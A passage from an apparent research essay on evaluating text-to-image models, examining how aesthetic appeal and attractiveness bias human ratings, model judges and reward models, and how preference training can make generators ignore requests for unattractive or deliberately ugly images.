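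The correlation therefore measures how closely preference varied with objects in this set of pairs, not how much people would mind a missing object. Many of the pairs may well have tied on objects. The sample prompts in the paper include "the Taj Mahal at sunrise" and "a tiger standing by some flowers", and most of the models could presumably draw a tiger and some flowers. PartiPrompts also has much harder prompts, such as one for a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses, standing in front of the Sydney Opera House with a sign on its chest. Parthasarathy and colleagues don't report how often the two images tied on objects, or how the correlation changed with the difficulty of the prompt.

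The "not relevant" option may have made the comparison between qualities less fair. Raters often chose it for artifacts when neither image had any, and for style when the prompt didn't specify one. If the analysis left those answers out, the correlations for artifacts and style came mostly from pairs with something to judge. Two images that both contained the tiger would more likely be rated "equal" on objects, and that pair would stay in the calculation. In the invented example, leaving out the ties would raise the correlation for objects from 0.31 to 1.

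Noise is a less convincing explanation. Random errors in the object ratings would also have lowered their correlation with a model's object ratings, but GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on objects than on any other question, with a correlation of 0.50. Restriction of range is compatible with this agreement, because a person and a model can both answer "equal" for most pairs and both notice when an object, such as an umbrella, is occasionally missing.

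So the low correlation is weak evidence that people don't care about requested objects. Better evidence would come from pairs in which one image lacks a requested object and the other includes it but is less attractive, since only those pairs require people to choose between fidelity and appeal.

### One person answering every question

Having one rater answer all seven questions about a pair tends to raise the correlations. A rater who likes the first image may favour it on every question, and a slip such as confusing the two images affects all seven answers. The range of models also tends to raise the correlations, because a pair comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a model two years newer will often have the same winner on beauty, anatomy and objects, even if the rater judges each one independently.

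But a halo effect can't easily explain the whole pattern. If a general impression were the only thing connecting the answers, and each quality correlated with overall preference at 0.7, any two qualities would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Parthasarathy and colleagues, however, describe the associations between aesthetics and style, and between anatomy and artifacts, as weak. The raters seem to have told these qualities apart reasonably well.

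A halo effect that is stronger for some questions than others is harder to rule out. A rater can check whether an umbrella is there, but asking which image is "aesthetically better" is close to asking which one the rater prefers. Liking an image for any reason therefore probably affects the answer about aesthetics more than the answer about objects. This would widen the gap between the two correlations even if missing objects and poor lighting bothered people equally.

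The choice of raters could have raised or lowered the correlations. AI researchers have seen many malformed hands and may weigh anatomy and artifacts more heavily than other people do. They may also be more tolerant of a missing object because they know how often models leave things out. To check, Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate a subset of the data. The students' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. Model rankings based on the researchers' overall ratings also correlated at 0.87 with rankings on ImgSys, a public arena for image models. These results are fairly reassuring, at least for groups like college students and arena visitors.

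Unreliable ratings would lower all the correlations, and the paper's main measure of reliability can't show by how much. Only one person rated each pair, so Parthasarathy and colleagues couldn't compute agreement about a pair and instead computed Krippendorff's alpha over all the ratings each model received. Two people who judge different images from one model may disagree because the images differ, or agree because the model is generally good. Neither result shows whether they would agree about the same pair.

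The check with the students is more informative because it compares ratings of the same material. If every rating had a reliability of 0.75, the low end of that range, Spearman's correction would raise an observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.40, which is still modest. Style and artifacts had the lowest alphas of the seven questions, yet both correlated strongly with overall preference, so low reliability doesn't explain why objects stood out.

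### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Parthasarathy and colleagues put the same questions to several vision-language models. The two best general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024 and now well out of date, so their scores are poor guides to current model judges. The table compares their ratings with the human ones.

| Question | GPT-4o, correlation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlation | GPT-4o, kappa | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kappa |
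|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Composition | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Artifacts | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Object adherence | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The paper describes the models as aligning well with people overall, which seems generous, because the students agreed with the researchers far more closely than either model did. In its usual form, kappa is stricter than correlation on a five-point scale because it counts near misses, such as "slightly better" in place of "significantly better", as full disagreements, but the students' kappas were also much higher than the models'. PickScore, a reward model trained on users' free choices, matched the overall ratings slightly better than GPT-4o on correlation (0.50) and slightly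 worse on kappa (0.16).

Claude's and GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with their aesthetic ratings, as people's did, but the other correlations differed. Claude's overall rating also correlated highly with object adherence, unlike the human raters'. Its ratings for aesthetics and anatomy were strongly correlated, as were those for composition and objects. GPT-4o's ratings of the six separate qualities hardly correlated with one another.

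Parthasarathy and colleagues read this as a failure by the models to learn how these qualities relate in human judgement. But a judge free of the halo effect would also produce weak correlations between different qualities, and so would noisy ratings. The procedures also differed, since people answered all the questions on one screen while the models got a separate prompt for each quality. Separate calls weakened the links between marks in Sunkavalli's essay study, so the format alone may account for part of the difference between people and models.

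The human and model ratings could form a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with six qualities measured by three methods. The table above gives the correlations for the same quality across methods. Discriminant evidence would also need correlations between different qualities, such as human aesthetic ratings and GPT-4o's object ratings, which Parthasarathy and colleagues don't report. If that correlation were also about 0.50, GPT-4o's agreement with people on objects would be much weaker evidence that it was judging objects specifically.

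The models' anatomy ratings are somewhat suspect. In a separate test, the models saw computer-rendered human bodies, half with normal joints and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator classified 78.2% of them correctly, while Claude got 52.0% and GPT-4o 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models tended to misjudge energetic poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. Yet on the image pairs, their anatomy ratings correlated with people's at about 0.4. They may have noticed cruder faults there, like missing limbs or misshapen objects, which also counted as anatomy. They may also have favoured the generally better image, which often has the better anatomy. The link between Claude's aesthetics and anatomy ratings fits this second explanation.

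Newer models can still treat qualities differently from people. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* compared people's written critiques of photographs with those by GPT-5.5 and eight open-weight models. The models covered nearly every aspect of a photo's aesthetics at similar depth, while people picked out a few. Writing a critique is a different task from choosing between two generated images, but a model judge that gives every aspect similar attention could weigh them differently from a person who chooses based on one.

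### Twenty-six models rated in 2023

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), a Stanford-led study by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), compared 26 models available by July 2023. This older study used more raters per image, with at least five crowd workers rating each image on its own from 1 to 5. For alignment, meaning instruction fidelity, they were asked, "How well does the image match the description?" For aesthetics, the options ranged from finding the image ugly to being able to "look at it all day".

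Lee and colleagues found that models good at alignment also tended to be good at reasoning, which covers prompts about counts, positions and word order. Aesthetics and originality rose together too. They published each model's win rate on every aspect, meaning the chance that it outscores another model picked at random. Across the 26 models, these win rates correlate as follows:

| Aspects | Correlation across models |
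|---|---|
| Alignment and reasoning | 0.75 |
| Alignment and photorealism | 0.50 |
| Alignment and aesthetics | 0.19 |
| Aesthetics and photorealism | −0.11 |
| Aesthetics and originality | 0.91 |

Raters answered the same question for reasoning as for alignment, whether the image matched the description, but mostly on different prompts. The 0.75 correlation between the two is therefore convergent evidence that the question measures something stable about a model. For aesthetics, raters answered a different question, again mostly on different prompts, and their ratings correlated much less with alignment. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, and it suggests that fidelity and beauty were distinct qualities in these models.

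The 0.91 is harder to interpret. Raters judged aesthetics and originality largely on the same kinds of prompts, such as logos, magazine covers and an artist's own requests. Models trained on art may really produce more beautiful and more original images, or raters may have called an image original because they liked it.

Lexica, a search engine that returned existing Stable Diffusion images instead of generating new ones, had a win rate of 74% on aesthetics but 4% on alignment. Excluding it raises the correlation between alignment and aesthetics from 0.19 to 0.31. Even with all 26 models, the statistical uncertainty range for the 0.19 correlation is about −0.2 to 0.5.

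The choice of models also restricted the range of general ability. More than half of the entries were versions of Stable Diffusion or systems built on it. Many differed more in artistic style or safety filtering than in their ability to draw what a prompt describes. The correlation would probably be higher in a pool with a wider range, such as one that included both 2023 models and current ones.

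HEIM's correlations compare whole models, while those of Parthasarathy and colleagues compare pairs of images, so the results don't contradict each other. People may prefer the prettier image in a pair even if the models that draw the prettiest images aren't the ones that follow prompts best. Such preferences would be a problem for anyone using a preference ranking to find the model that follows instructions best.

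### Separating the raters

With several raters per pair, one person could judge objects, another aesthetics and a third overall preference. This would remove the halo effect that comes from one person answering every question, because one rater's passing mood or personal taste could no longer link the answers. A bias shared by all three would remain, for example if beautiful lighting made everyone less likely to notice a missing umbrella.

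Some evaluations already collect enough judgements for this. For *Alchemist* (2025), three trained assessors independently compared each pair of images on relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and defects. *Alchemist* took the majority vote on each criterion and tested each separately for a difference between models. *F-Bench* collected 491,000 ratings of 12,000 AI-generated faces on several qualities, or about 41 ratings per image. With individual raters' answers, researchers could check whether two qualities correlate less when different people rate them than when one person rates both. A large drop would indicate a halo, if the comparison allowed for ordinary disagreement between raters.

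## Attractive faces and the wording of the rating question

A researcher who wants raters to judge only how well an image is made can tell them to ignore how much they like it. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether raters can follow that instruction when the images show human faces. Faces suit the test because a photograph of a plain person can be technically as good as one of an attractive person.

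One of the researchers' instructions asked about "fidelity/quality", where "fidelity" means image quality, as it does in ImageReward's rating form. So the rating experiment shows how appeal affects judgements of quality. Instruction fidelity becomes relevant later, when the researchers use a reward model to alter images of a face that the prompt describes as unattractive.

### Photographs that raters thought were generated

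Mannering and colleagues recruited 47 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each question showed four faces for the participant to rank. Participants believed that software had generated all of them, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants, chosen at random, ranked the faces by fidelity or quality, and the others ranked them by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated how attractive each face was. At the end they learned about the deception and could withdraw their answers.

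The real photographs matter because errors in a generated face can make it both unattractive and badly made. A crooked eye, for example, lowers both ratings, and a correlation that arises this way isn't a sign of bias. Real photographs don't have generation errors, so if raters comparing only photographs still rate the better-looking person's higher, such errors can't be the reason.

This comparison assumes that the photographs of attractive and unattractive people were equally well made. Only 0.38% of CelebA-HQ's images are labelled "Blurry", and none of the images in the study were. But better-looking celebrities may have had better photographers, and the original files varied widely in size. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which introduced the collection, reports that they ranged from 43 × 55 to 6732 × 8984 pixels. One neural network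 removed compression artifacts and another enlarged the images fourfold. The researchers then kept the best 30,000 of 202,599, using an automatic measure that penalised blur. This selection made the collection more even, but software had filled in some of the detail in these "real" photographs.

Mannering and colleagues also ran the images through MaskCLIP, a detector of generated images. In 87 of the 100 questions, it gave the generated faces a higher average probability of being fake than the photographs. This supports their view that the photographs were more realistic than the generated faces, but it doesn't show that all the photographs were equally realistic.

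More attractive faces ranked higher. The two tests gave p-values of 0.0018 and 0.0006, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if attractiveness made no difference. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but the order of the questions might. Someone who has just ranked a face highest may call it attractive to be consistent, or because they have come to like it.

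Makowski, Te and colleagues, in *Too beautiful to be fake* (2025), used the opposite order. Their 150 participants rated 109 real faces for attractiveness and were only then told, falsely, that about half were generated. On average, participants judged 44% of the faces fake. Among faces of the sex they were attracted to, men were more likely to judge attractive faces real, while women were more likely to judge both attractive and unattractive faces real than those in between. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation in these judgements. Attractiveness can therefore affect how real a face seems even when people rate attractiveness first, but the effect was much too small to suggest that perceived realism drives the rankings.

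Images of different people also differ in age, expression and lighting. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, avoided this by comparing images of the same 462 people before and after a beauty filter. None of the 2,748 raters saw both versions of the same person. Raters scored the filtered versions higher on intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness as well as attractiveness, which is strong evidence for a halo effect in judgements of people. The design would work less well for judgements of image quality, because smoothing skin and removing wrinkles also changes the quality of the image.

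### How much the instruction changed

Raters told to judge fidelity favoured attractive faces less than raters told to follow their aesthetic preference (one-sided p = 0.028). A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would usually double the p-value to about 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The study had 47 participants, all from one website, so the result needs repeating.

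A simulated leaderboard shows how small the effect was. From each set of four faces, Mannering and colleagues took a less attractive photograph and a more attractive generated face, treated them as members of two competing teams, and used the participants' rankings to decide who won. They then computed Elo ratings 10,000 times, shuffling the order of the contests. On average the generated team led by about 124 points:

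| Instruction | Lead of the attractive generated faces | Implied share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity or quality | about 117 points | 66% |
| Aesthetic preference | about 131 points | 68% |

Asking about fidelity moved the implied share of wins by about two percentage points. If the photographs were better made, raters who followed the fidelity instruction perfectly should have put them ahead. The 10,000 runs reuse the same votes, so they remove the effect of contest order but can't show how other raters would have voted.

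Mannering and colleagues consider the wording result more durable than their statistical correction, since better wording could keep some of the bias out of the data. The simulation suggests it would keep out little. Slowing raters down might also help. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less bias, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly, and careful people may simply be both slower and less biased.

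The researchers also reversed the selection, matching more attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces, and the photographs won narrowly. The attractiveness gap was much smaller than in the original contest, so the narrow win doesn't by itself show that raters favoured generated images. In the original contest, the generated faces had an average attractiveness rating of 67.9 and the photographs 34.1, a gap of 33.8. In the reversed one, the photographs averaged 63.5 and the generated faces 53.7, a gap of 9.8. If the winning side's lead grew in proportion to the gap, and nothing else mattered, the photographs would lead by about 36 points.

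The gaps differ because the generated faces were more attractive overall. If each set contained two photographs and two generated faces, these averages work out to an overall rating of about 61 for the generated faces and 49 for the photographs. When Mannering and colleagues varied the gap more finely, the photographs' rating tended to rise with their relative attractiveness, although some points were based on few pairs.

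These contests show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but they don't measure how much it distorts existing ones. The researchers chose the pairs to produce a large gap, and every image was a portrait. In a public arena, many prompts are for things other than faces, and competing models may generate similarly attractive faces.

### The same preference in reward models

Reward models learn from human choices, so they may learn this preference too. To test for it, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They made four edits to each portrait for each of 40 attributes, including attractiveness, youth and an oval face, which produced 16,000 images. They gave the prompt "a photo of a face" to the reward models that require one, and correlated the models' scores with the strength of each edit.

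The correlations with edited attractiveness appear below, beside what raters were told about looks and the type of network each reward model adapts.

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Raters' instructions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Appeal first | CLIP |
| PickScore | 0.64 | No criteria | CLIP |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Aesthetics, text match and coherence, in no stated order | Qwen2-VL |
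| MPS | 0.49 | Separate choices for several qualities, and one overall | CLIP |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Usually quality and harmlessness first | BLIP |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for every model except ImageReward, where it came fourth. For MPS, a pointy nose tied with it to two decimal places. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for two comparison scorers, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which rates how good an image looks. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 all started from CLIP, so they probably acquired the preference from training on human choices.

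Editing a face to look more attractive may also have made it look younger or made the image cleaner, and a reward model could be responding to those changes. Mannering and colleagues therefore checked unedited photographs, using mainly HPSv3 because most of the other reward models were trained only on generated images. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections. This corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores, and differences in photography could account for some of that 12%.

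They also ran a LASSO regression on the CelebA-HQ photographs. This method predicts HPSv3's score from all the attributes at once and drops the weaker predictors as a penalty increases. Attractiveness dropped out only when the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attributes, wearing a hat and having an oval face, dropped out at 0.25. Attractiveness is therefore the best single predictor of the score, though it has an advantage over labels for individual features because it summarises many of them.

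In HPSv3, some of this may come from the choice of photographs. *HPSv3* kept only those that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top 10% of their category. If the portraits among them showed unusually attractive people, and raters preferred them to generated images for their realism, the reward model could have learned to treat attractiveness as a sign of quality.

The ranking in the table fits the raters' instructions fairly well, with HPSv2.1 at the top and ImageReward at the bottom. But five reward models can't show that the instructions caused the difference. ImageReward also used a different network and different images, and its raters were trained and scored each image before ranking. The network affects accuracy even when the data is the same. When Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with CLIP in place of BLIP, its accuracy on human preferences fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. A fair test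 would train one network twice, on rankings of the same images collected under two different instructions.

Captioning each edited face with a description written by a language model also tended to lower the correlations, and for ImageReward it removed the correlation. A specific caption gives the reward model more to check besides the face's general appearance. However, ImageReward has other biases about faces. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that using it to optimise images changed the apparent race of the people shown.

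### Raising the reward for "an unattractive face"

Mannering and colleagues tested what happens when a developer uses the score to improve images, which a correlation does not show. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and a method called ReNO. Their image generators turn random noise and a prompt into a picture. ReNO scores the picture with a reward model, adjusts the noise in the direction that should raise the score, and generates the picture again, all without changing the generator. The researchers ran 20 such steps on 5,000 images per generator, using HPSv2.1, a reward model that takes both the prompt and the picture as input.

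A separate model, trained on human attractiveness labels, estimated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. During optimisation, the average for the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348. PixArt-α had followed the instruction before optimisation, and the reward increased as it stopped doing so. SDXL-Turbo had followed the instruction less well to begin with, and its average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The attractiveness model is fairly crude, with 81% accuracy at separating faces labelled attractive from the rest, but the change for PixArt-α is too large to dismiss as error.

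HPSv2.1 might have processed the prompt incorrectly, perhaps treating "unattractive" much like "attractive", but that would explain at most part of the result, because attractiveness also rose under the neutral prompt "a photo of a face". The result is also to be expected from HPD v2's instructions, which put appeal first.

Using HPSv2.1 alone probably made the problem worse. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models, partly to avoid images that exploit the faults of any one model. It also tests each reward separately with the generator SD-Turbo, on prompts that assign colours to objects. The table shows how well the colours matched the prompt and the images' scores from an aesthetic predictor.

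| Reward optimised | Colour match | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.647 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.611 |
| All four together | 0.783 | 5.704 |

ImageReward improved the colour match most but slightly lowered the aesthetic score. HPSv2 and PickScore improved both, with smaller gains in colour match. So rewards that favour appeal don't always conflict with the prompt, since a yellow reindeer can be made both more yellow and more beautiful. They conflict when the prompt asks for something that raters would normally rank lower.

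ReNO changes one image at a time, whereas fine-tuning changes the generator for everyone who uses it. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. Over three passes through the training data, the faces from both models became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also had fewer visible defects, so the training did improve quality somewhat.

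Preference training is common. The researchers checked the documentation of 18 openly available image models on a public leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had undergone some form of preference training, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. If such training makes unattractive faces hard to produce, an illustrator who needs a weathered villain loses some control. Users may have trouble with such requests anyway, since *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that prompts for features considered undesirable could produce sexualised images.

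### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a preference score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. To remove the dependence, they adjust each score after the reward model has produced it:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is the face's predicted attractiveness, and β₀ and β₁ are two numbers fitted to a sample of images. When a reward model gives attractive faces higher scores, β₀ is negative. If β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1.3, a portrait with a score of 9.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 ends up at 8.5, and so does a portrait with a score of 8.0 and an attractiveness of 0.4, because the correction attributes the whole original difference between them to attractiveness.

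The fitting procedure chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

where Ŝ is the adjusted score. The squared difference keeps adjusted scores close to the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero when they are independent and, unlike a correlation, it also detects curved relationships. The number λ sets how much removing the dependence matters compared with preserving the scores.

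*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a related objective for reward models that score text. It applies the penalty during training, so the model learns to predict preferences while encoding less information about the unwanted attribute. Adjusting scores after the model has produced them takes much less computation and requires no access to the model's training.

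Mannering and colleagues tested their correction on 10,000 face images from each of five generators, fitting it on 1,000 and checking it on the other 9,000. These are the correlations between predicted attractiveness and score before and after:

| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
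| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

The correction reduced every correlation to 0.11 or less. But because the researchers fitted it separately to each generator, it would do little to correct a leaderboard. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so the best β₁ is the one that keeps the average adjustment at zero. Each generator's average score therefore barely changes, and a generator that makes every face attractive keeps its advantage. Fitting one correction to all the generators' images together would avoid this.

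Lower correlations also don't show that the adjusted scores measure quality better. A misshapen iris or unnatural teeth can make a generated face less attractive, and the correction then raises the image's score because of that defect. Mannering and colleagues didn't test whether the adjusted scores agree more closely with human judgements of quality or instruction fidelity. Pairs of images showing the same person with different defects would help to separate the person's attractiveness from the image's defects, as would human ratings of defects alone.

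Whether users would want the correction depends on what they asked for. Someone who requests a glamorous film star wants an attractive face, so lowering the scores of attractive faces would penalise the images that follow the instruction best. The researchers intend to exempt such prompts, but their formula contains no term for the prompt, so a developer would have to identify those prompts separately. Many prompts also request beauty only implicitly. Someone who asks for a perfume advertisement probably expects an attractive model, though the prompt may never mention beauty. If a prompt asks for an unattractive face, removing the bonus for beauty would help, but a score that fully reflected the instruction would have to penalise beauty.

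Users may also prefer an attractive face when the prompt doesn't suggest one. If the score is meant to predict which portrait they will choose, subtracting attractiveness removes useful information and should make the prediction worse. If the score is meant to measure whether a generator draws faces well or follows instructions, the same subtraction could make it more accurate, as long as it doesn't also remove evidence of defects.

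## Tests where the better-looking output disobeys the request

Mannering and colleagues saw a reward model's bias toward beauty most clearly when the prompt asked for an unattractive face, because any gain in beauty then made the output less faithful to the prompt. Researchers can build tests on that principle. They pair an output that follows the prompt with one that looks or reads better but doesn't, and record which one a scorer rates higher. The scorer may be a reward model, a model judge, or software that measures how well images match text.

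### Pairs in which fidelity and appeal disagree

In an ordinary collection of outputs, the more faithful output in a pair is usually also the more appealing one, since better models tend to do better on both. Suppose this holds for 90% of pairs. A scorer that responds only to appeal will then pick the more faithful output 90% of the time, and it would look like an excellent measure of fidelity in a validation study. It is wrong on the other 10%, so it would score 0% on a test made up only of those pairs, while a scorer that responds only to fidelity would score 100%.

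Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because a scorer that can't tell which output follows the prompt will get about half the pairs right by guessing, even if it doesn't favor polish. Guessing can't produce accuracy well below 50% over many pairs, so the scorer must be favoring something about the disobedient outputs. To interpret accuracy between 50% and 100%, a researcher needs control pairs in which one output contains the same error but both are equally appealing. If the scorer catches the error in the control pairs and misses it in the conflicting ones, appeal is the likely reason.

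The result also depends on how the researcher builds the pairs. A scorer that gives fidelity a weight of 3 and appeal a weight of 1 ranks the faithful output higher if that output leads by 0.5 on fidelity and trails by 0.8 on appeal, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 0.8. With a fidelity lead of only 0.2 and the same 0.8 deficit on appeal, the faithful output loses. Almost any scorer will fail if the disobedience is slight enough and the difference in appeal large enough.

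These tests also don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs where the better-looking output also follows the request better, and on 40% of pairs where it doesn't. The judge would be right about 92% of the time if 5% of everyday pairs contained a conflict, but 73% of the time if 40% did. A forced-conflict test can measure the 40% accuracy, but estimating the share of conflicts requires a sample of real requests and outputs.

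### Requests for ugly pictures

In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for faults that people usually avoid, such as blur, clashing colours, bad lighting and gloomy moods. Artists have often wanted these. The Dadaists, for example, used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War.

The researchers started from 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly drew two to four visual qualities from VisionReward, a dataset whose guidelines describe what earns a bad mark for each quality. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then worked those descriptions into the caption. For example, a request for a dog beside a bicycle might become one for the same scene in murky light with a smeared background.

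Ten generators each made one image from the plain caption and one from the ugly prompt. Qwen3-VL picked the image that better matched the ugly prompt, and the generator succeeded if that was the one made from that prompt. Eighteen people labelled a sample of 40, and excluding ties, Qwen3-VL's picks matched theirs 92% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also measured conventional quality by scoring both images with HPSv3 against the plain caption. A low score for the second image therefore matches the user's request.

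| Generator | Training emphasis | HPSv3, plain caption | HPSv3, ugly prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| PrefFlux | Complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | Base model | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
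| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| The same, GenEval version | Objects, counts and positions | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

DanceFlux did worst, and its attempts at ugly images scored higher on conventional quality than Flux Dev's ordinary pictures. DanceFlux and Playground both succeeded significantly less often than the models Guo and colleagues compared them with. The difference was not significant for the PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (p = 0.57), although its ugly images were much more polished than the base model's. The success rate doesn't reflect this because any advantage over the generator's own ordinary image counts, however small, so a picture that is slightly dimmer than usual can pass.

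Flux Krea's result shows that preference training doesn't have to make a generator worse at following instructions. But Krea's developers started from an earlier, less processed version of Flux, so the comparison with Flux Dev doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

To test whether DanceFlux was simply unable to compose an ugly picture from scratch, the researchers gave it and Flux Krea pictures that Nano Banana had already made ugly, along with the prompts asking for ugliness. Both models cleaned the pictures up, raising HPSv3 scores by 2.2 points for Krea and 3.1 for DanceFlux.

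### Reward models given the same requests

To test the reward models, Guo and colleagues showed each one the ugly prompt with both images and checked whether it gave the higher score to the image that Qwen3-VL had judged the better match. They excluded ties.

| Scorer | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Matching images with texts | 96.5% |
| CLIP | Matching images with texts | 91.3% |
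| PickScore | Users' free choices | 85.1% |
| HPS | Images users sent back for refinement | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Rankings with quality and harmlessness usually first | 76.2% |
| MPS | Choices on separate qualities and overall | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Rankings with appeal first | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Choices on aesthetics, text match and coherence | 38.1% |

HPSv3 scored well below 50%, so it favoured the conventional picture even when the prompt asked for the other one. CLIP and BLIP scored high, so the prompts weren't too complicated for small models. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 all started from CLIP and did worse than it, so preference training probably lowered their accuracy. HPSv3 has a different starting point, so this comparison doesn't apply to it.

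The two reward models trained on users' own choices did better than those trained on ratings made under researchers' criteria. One would expect this if rating rules that put appeal first carry over into the models' scores. But as with the edited faces, the reward models also differ in other ways.

On Mannering and colleagues' edited faces, PickScore favoured attractiveness almost as strongly as HPSv2.1 did. But when the prompt asked for something ugly, PickScore usually followed it, while HPSv2.1 did little better than chance. A correlation with attractiveness when the prompt leaves looks open may therefore not show whether a scorer will follow a prompt that asks for ugliness.

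The F1 scores published beside most of the accuracy figures imply that the ugly image was the right answer in about 90% or more of the pairs. A scorer that always preferred the uglier image, whatever the prompt, would therefore have scored near the top. Nothing suggests that CLIP or BLIP does this, but measuring accuracy on the same pairs with the plain caption would have ruled it out.

In a smaller experiment, Nano Banana generated a picture of a happy face and then edited it to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, BLIP scored the matching picture higher than the happy one 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness. HPSv3 did so 19%, 32% and 44% of the time. Because the pictures in each pair differ in little besides the expression, this is the study's clearest evidence that HPSv3 favours cheerful images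 over requested ones.

### Real paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored famous artworks, using captions that a language model wrote to describe only what each picture contains. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a 1904 painting with deliberately unnatural colours, a score of 1.73, although the accompanying text mentioned Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. Nano Banana's ordinary images averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the Matisse scored about three and a half standard deviations below that average. The researchers then scored roughly 10,000 paintings in many styles, including abstract ones. Some reward models scored these lower than the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini.

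These scores are weaker evidence than the paired tests. Reward models of this type learn only from comparisons between outputs for the same prompt, so a score of 1.73 for one prompt and 12.1 for another needn't mean that the model prefers the second picture. Reward models were also trained on few paintings, and may score them low for that reason.

Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter, because a generator trained on such scores will learn to avoid these styles anyway. That doesn't quite follow, because training pushes a generator toward whichever pictures score higher for the same prompt. If every Fauvist picture scored 1.73 and every alternative scored 1, training would favour Fauvism. An experiment could settle this by giving the reward model the Matisse and a glossy generated version of the same scene, with the same caption asking for Fauvism.

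### Autonomy and attractive defaults

Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists statistically, but they object that a generator trained toward it serves an imaginary average person, who may differ from the actual user. When a user explicitly asks for a harsh picture and gets a pretty one, the developer's idea of a good picture has replaced the user's, and the user has no way to decline it. Guo and colleagues suspect that developers sometimes also have their own reputations in mind.

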